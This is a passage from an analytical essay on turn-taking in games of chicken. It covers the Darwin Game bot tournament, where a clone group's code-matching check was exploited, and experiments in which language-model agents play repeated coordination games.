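A simplified calculation shows how the clones' hostility helped the imitator. Suppose clones and outsiders get nothing from each other because neither side backs down, while all other pairs take turns. If clones make up a quarter of the pool, each averages 62.5 points, because only a quarter of its opponents cooperate with it. An outsider averages 187.5, and an imitator that cooperates with both sides averages 250. The clones do better than the outsiders only if they make up more than half the pool.

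The real clones became hostile gradually, and some outsiders gave way to them, so the actual differences were smaller. But in an unofficial run, which lsusr had mistakenly started without AbstractSpyTreeBot, the clones did lose ground as their hostility grew. *The Darwin Game—Rounds 10 to 20* covers the start of this decline. All the clones had died out by round 60, and *The Darwin Game—Rounds 21-500* lists four survivors at round 500: EarlyBirdMimicBot, MeasureBot, BendBot and a bot called LiamGoddard.

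Three of those survivors were not in the group, so we can't attribute the clones' defeat to the imitator alone. The clones may have been too few to fight everyone else. Multicore wondered who would have won without the imitator, but neither run shows this.

A bot could also do well without reading code. Insub's CooperateBot, which came second, started by claiming 2. It chose at random until the two claims added up to 5, then copied its opponent's last claim. This is close to the strategy Lau and Mui had proposed for agents without labels. EarlyBirdMimicBot could simulate opponents, but it was so cautious that it simulated only two bots, which Multicore had persuaded other people to submit for this purpose. Multicore concluded that the simulation had been unnecessary.

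Mowshowitz explained why one bot could take over even when all the survivors cooperated. Copies of the same bot coordinated perfectly, while different bots usually lost a few points before they began taking turns. Suppose two bots score 250 against their own copies and 247 against each other. If one makes up 60% of the pool, its copies average 248.8 points and the other's average 248.2. The more common bot's share grows a little in each round, which increases its advantage in the next.

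### The earlier game, with a signal instead of a check

In Mowshowitz's class, about 30 programs competed under similar rules. A student called David organised a group whose bots would identify themselves by claiming 2, 0 and 2 on the first three turns. These bots would cooperate with any bot that sent the same signal and claim 3 against all other bots.

A bot that sent the signal could still treat outsiders however its author liked. David and two others sent the signal but also cooperated with outsiders. After the first round, their scores had risen from 100 to about 130, while the loyal members had about 98. The loyal members died out, and David, the two others and Mowshowitz soon shared the whole pool.

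Signaling also lost points for members. Two members that met each earned 4 points in the first three turns, when taking turns would have earned them an average of 7.5. The clones' code check took no turns and was much harder to fake. Of the three members known to have looked for a way past it, only Multicore succeeded. But one success was enough to exploit the group, because an imitator in either game got the group's cooperation without losing points by fighting outsiders.

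### What matching code leaves open

The clones' check compared a tidied copy of the text, while Python ran the original. A match therefore showed that the two copies had the same lines, but not that Python would execute those lines.

The members discussed fixes afterwards. A character-by-character comparison of the original text before the payload would have caught Multicore's substitution, but some computers mark line breaks differently from others, so it could also have made honest clones reject each other. Another member had suggested limiting each payload to a single line, but Vanilla_cabs had worried that this would lead some members to submit bots that didn't work.

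Tennenholtz's three-line program avoids this problem by requiring the whole text to match, with no tidying and no payload. Even then, two programs with the same text can behave in ways their authors didn't intend if they receive the wrong inputs.

This happened to the clones in another run, which lsusr called the Mutant Game. The tournament software mistakenly gave each bot its own last claim instead of its opponent's, and always gave the round number as 0. According to *The Mutant Game*, the clones still recognised each other, but every pairing ended 300 to 200 instead of 250 each. One clone claimed 3 on every turn while the other claimed 2. Since the rule for going first depended on the round number, the same clone won each time the two met.

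The shared code was meant to be fair, and the members' bots had checked it, but it now let some clones exploit others. By round 30, a clone called Akrasia Bot had 950 copies and another called CloneBot had 8.

As a group, the clones did better in this run than in the official one. A 300–200 split wastes no points, and the errors also misled the outsiders about their opponents' moves. *The Mutant Game—Rounds 31 to 90* (2020) reports that the last outsider died out in round 46. EarlyBirdMimicBot lasted until round 243, and Taleuntum's clone won.

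## Language-model agents that alternate in step

The clones in the Darwin Game took turns because their authors had written a rule for who went first. A language model can play chicken without such a rule. An experimenter describes the game in a prompt, asks for a move, reports the result and asks again. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that some small models alternate between moves almost perfectly, but that both players usually make the same move in the same round.

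Lorè and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two copies of the same model played one of four games for ten rounds, without knowing the number of rounds. Half of the pairs could exchange one-sentence messages before each move. The researchers also used six cover stories, such as rival firms or close friends. They ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game, cover story and messaging condition, 19,200 in total.

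One of the games was chicken, with T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. These payoffs lie on the border between Games A and B. T + S and 2R are both 6, so each player averages 3 per round whether the two take turns or both always yield.

### Switching at the same time

Without messages, both agents switched moves after every round in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs and 526 of 599 Granite pairs. In 88.2% of these Qwen pairs and 79.7% of these Granite pairs, the agents switched in step, both yielding in one round and both daring in the next. The other 69 Qwen pairs and 107 Granite pairs took turns throughout.

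| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In step | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| Taking turns | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | 3 |

Over ten rounds, an agent that alternates in step with the other earns 15 points, half the 30 it would earn by taking turns. Even the mixed equilibrium, in which each agent dares two thirds of the time, averages 1.67 points per round, slightly more than the 1.5 from alternating in step.

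An agent that switches every round behaves the same way in both rows of the table, which differ only in the opening moves. Two such agents rotate perfectly if they open with different moves, but otherwise they make matching moves for the whole game. Choosing the opening moves by fair coin tosses would have put half of the pairs into rotation, but two copies of a model with almost the same prompt usually opened with the same move.

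This is the problem that identical agents face in a single round, repeated ten times. The prompts gave the Qwen and Granite agents a label they could have used, because they identified each agent's counterpart by number. A rule such as "Agent 0 dares in odd rounds" would have been enough, but nothing in the prompts suggested one.

Either agent could have broken the pattern by repeating a move once. Suppose both have just yielded and are about to dare. If one yields again, it gets 1 instead of 0, the other gets 5 instead of 0, and they take turns from then on if both keep switching. If both yield again, they get 3 each instead of crashing, but they are still in step. Lau and Mui's strategy, which draws moves at random until they differ, would usually get the agents out of step within a few rounds.

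Lorè and colleagues rule out random play and copying as explanations for the pattern. An agent that picks its moves at random with fixed odds switches at most half the time on average, while Qwen switched 99.5% of the time. Agents that copy each other's last move can't alternate in step either. If they start with the same move, they repeat it forever, and if they start with different moves, they take turns.

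In Harmony, another of the four games, one move is better whatever the other player does, and both players get their highest payoff by always choosing it. Both Qwen agents switched after every round in 591 of 600 pairs there too, so the alternation doesn't seem to be a failed attempt at sharing the prize either. Lorè and colleagues suggest that a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer would fit the results. They didn't test this by changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds, and they never swapped the labels A and B, so the cause is still unclear.

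### What the messages changed

Messages greatly reduced switching in Qwen and Granite. In chicken, they also raised the average payoff of all four models:

| | Switching, no messages | Switching, messages | Crashes, no messages | Crashes, messages | Payoff, no messages | Payoff, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.5% | 12.6% | 43.5% | 2.8% | 1.70 | 2.92 |
| Granite | 98.5% | 19.1% | 38.6% | 9.5% | 1.84 | 2.72 |
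| Gemma | 53.8% | 25.8% | 12.1% | 8.8% | 2.64 | 2.74 |
| Falcon | 42.5% | 30.3% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 2.81 | 2.87 |

Every outcome except a crash gives a pair 6 points in total, so the crash rates can be calculated from the payoffs. Higher payoffs therefore mean only that the agents crashed less, whether through turn-taking or mutual yielding. The increase came from mutual yielding, since the share of rounds in which both agents yielded rose from 48% to 75%, averaged over the four models, while the share in which exactly one dared fell from 27% to 18%.

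With these payoffs, the agents lost nothing by yielding together instead of taking turns. In Game B, the same change would raise their average from 1 to 2, which is still less than the 3 they would get by taking turns. Lorè and colleagues paired every model with itself, so their results don't show how these agents would respond to an opponent that keeps daring.

The agents had little chance to arrange a rotation. Their instructions limited messages to about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) and told them not to disclose their moves or strategy, so saying "I'll go first" would have broken the rules.

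To test how messages affected decisions, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from all four games with the latest message altered and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this probability by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Irrelevant text beginning "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4 points. When the prompt presented the same text as a message from the partner, the probability rose by 8.2 points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any text before the decision, though Qwen also responded to what its partner appeared to have said.

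The latest message made almost no difference for Granite in these replays, although messages had cut its switching by 73.5 points in the full games. Earlier messages, or Granite's own words, may have mattered more. In chicken between close friends, messages made Falcon switch more often.

Another test suggests that a model can alternate while choosing each move confidently. Lorè and colleagues removed one component of Qwen's internal activity while it played a prisoner's dilemma with messages. Switching rose from 6% to 70%, but the model still put most of its probability on a single move in each round.

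Messages have not consistently helped in other experiments. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes, with payoffs of 10 and 7. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost complete failure to moderate coordination. With messages, which were often hundreds of characters long, it improved only slightly. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. The results varied by language and had wide margins of error, so they are weak evidence that messages do harm, but they are a reason not to assume that messages help.

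### Predicting a rotation without joining it

GPT-4 had the opposite problem to Qwen. It kept making the same move when it should have alternated. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. They paired GPT-4 in ten-round Battle of the Sexes with a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do.

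GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so it matched the program in only half of the rounds. GPT-4 averaged 5 points per round and the program 3.5, when alternating together would have given each 8.5. Akata and colleagues reworded the game, changed its payoffs and shuffled the options, but GPT-4 still did not alternate. When they changed which option it preferred, it chose the new favourite every time.

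The model could nevertheless recognise the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. When it observed a game between two other players, it did so from round 3. When they asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5.

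The same prompt helped when GPT-4 played with people. In an experiment with 195 participants, those who played Battle of the Sexes against the prompted version coordinated more often and earned more than those who played against the ordinary version. They were also more likely to think their partner was human.

Asking an agent to predict its partner's next move helps when the partner already follows a pattern the agent can join. It would help two Qwen agents that alternate in step only if just one of them acted on its prediction. If both predicted that the other would dare, both would yield, and their moves would still be identical.

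Later models differed widely in how well they coordinated. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that by the end of repeated games of Battle of the Sexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was coordinating almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well. Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated even though it has about fifty times as many parameters as the models Lorè and colleagues tested, so size alone does not ensure coordination.

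### Newer models and the use of labels

Two hosted models from 2026 did much better in single-round games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told copies of 13 models only that their counterparts were running the same model. The copies could not communicate. A score of 0 meant that their joint payoff equalled that of the worst equilibrium that treats them alike, and a score of 1 meant that it was the highest possible.

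In chicken, most of the 11 smaller open models scored near 0, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna had strongly positive scores. But two players can score high in chicken by both yielding. Copies of Gemma 3 12B probably did this, since they scored 0.76 in chicken but below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, where players gain only by choosing different moves.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both kinds of game. Identical copies can't reliably make different moves by chance, so they must have used some difference between them. Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies as Players 1 and 2, but later write that no player index was available to break the tie. If each copy could see its number, or whether its moves were the rows or columns of the payoff table, it had a label that could break the tie. The result would then show that a newer model can use a label without being given a rule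 for it, which Qwen and Granite failed to do.

Coordinating by a label, such as a player's seat, can bring back exploitation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports games of Battle of the Sexes between different open models. In eleven of twelve pairings, the agents settled mostly or entirely on the outcome that the player in seat A preferred, whichever model sat there. That outcome was also listed first, so the order of the options may have caused the result. Either way, the agents avoided a mismatch by letting the player in the same seat win.

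The in-step alternation that Lorè and colleagues found may not carry over to larger models. Their agents had to answer with a single letter, and none were models trained to reason at length before answering. But the success of two hosted models in single-round games doesn't show that such models would take turns fairly over repeated rounds.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including two versions of chicken. Twenty of the 25 scored below 0.09 on an index of how often they took the risky option. Models this cautious would rarely crash, but in Game B they would waste most of the prize by yielding together. The nine models that Affonso classed as frontier played only against fixed strategies, usually once each, so this survey also can't show whether two of them would learn to take turns.

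Affonso also found that behaviour changed sharply between versions from the same company. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. Cooperation rose between Google's models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. An agent's owner therefore can't assume that an arrangement that worked with one version will still work after an upgrade.

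### Telling agents how alike they are

None of these experimenters gave the agents a shared coin. The nearest thing was a similarity score that both agents could see. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 80% similar to their own. In a prisoner's dilemma, six of nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. In chicken, the score affected behaviour mostly when it was low.

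A similarity score doesn't assign roles as a coin does. Kundu and colleagues model an agent that expects its opponent to copy any change of strategy with a probability equal to the score. At 100%, the agents choose whichever strategy is best if both use it. In the study's version of chicken, a lone darer gets 1, a lone yielder loses 1, each agent loses 10 in a crash, and each gets 0 if both yield. Both agents therefore yield, and they lose nothing by it because taking turns would also average 0. In Game B, they would each dare a quarter of the time and average 2.25, less than the 3 they would get from a coin or from taking turns.

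Models may also rely too readily on such a signal. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise. These agents had no way to check the scores, whereas a program that reads a randomness beacon can check the signature on each value.

Kundu and colleagues also had models judge their similarity by reading each other's answers and written reasoning. This is closer to reading an opponent's code, although written reasoning doesn't bind an agent to a move as a submitted program does. The models consistently rated each other as highly similar. That could be a serious mistake in chicken, where an agent that yields because it expects its opponent to reason the same way will lose to one that dares.
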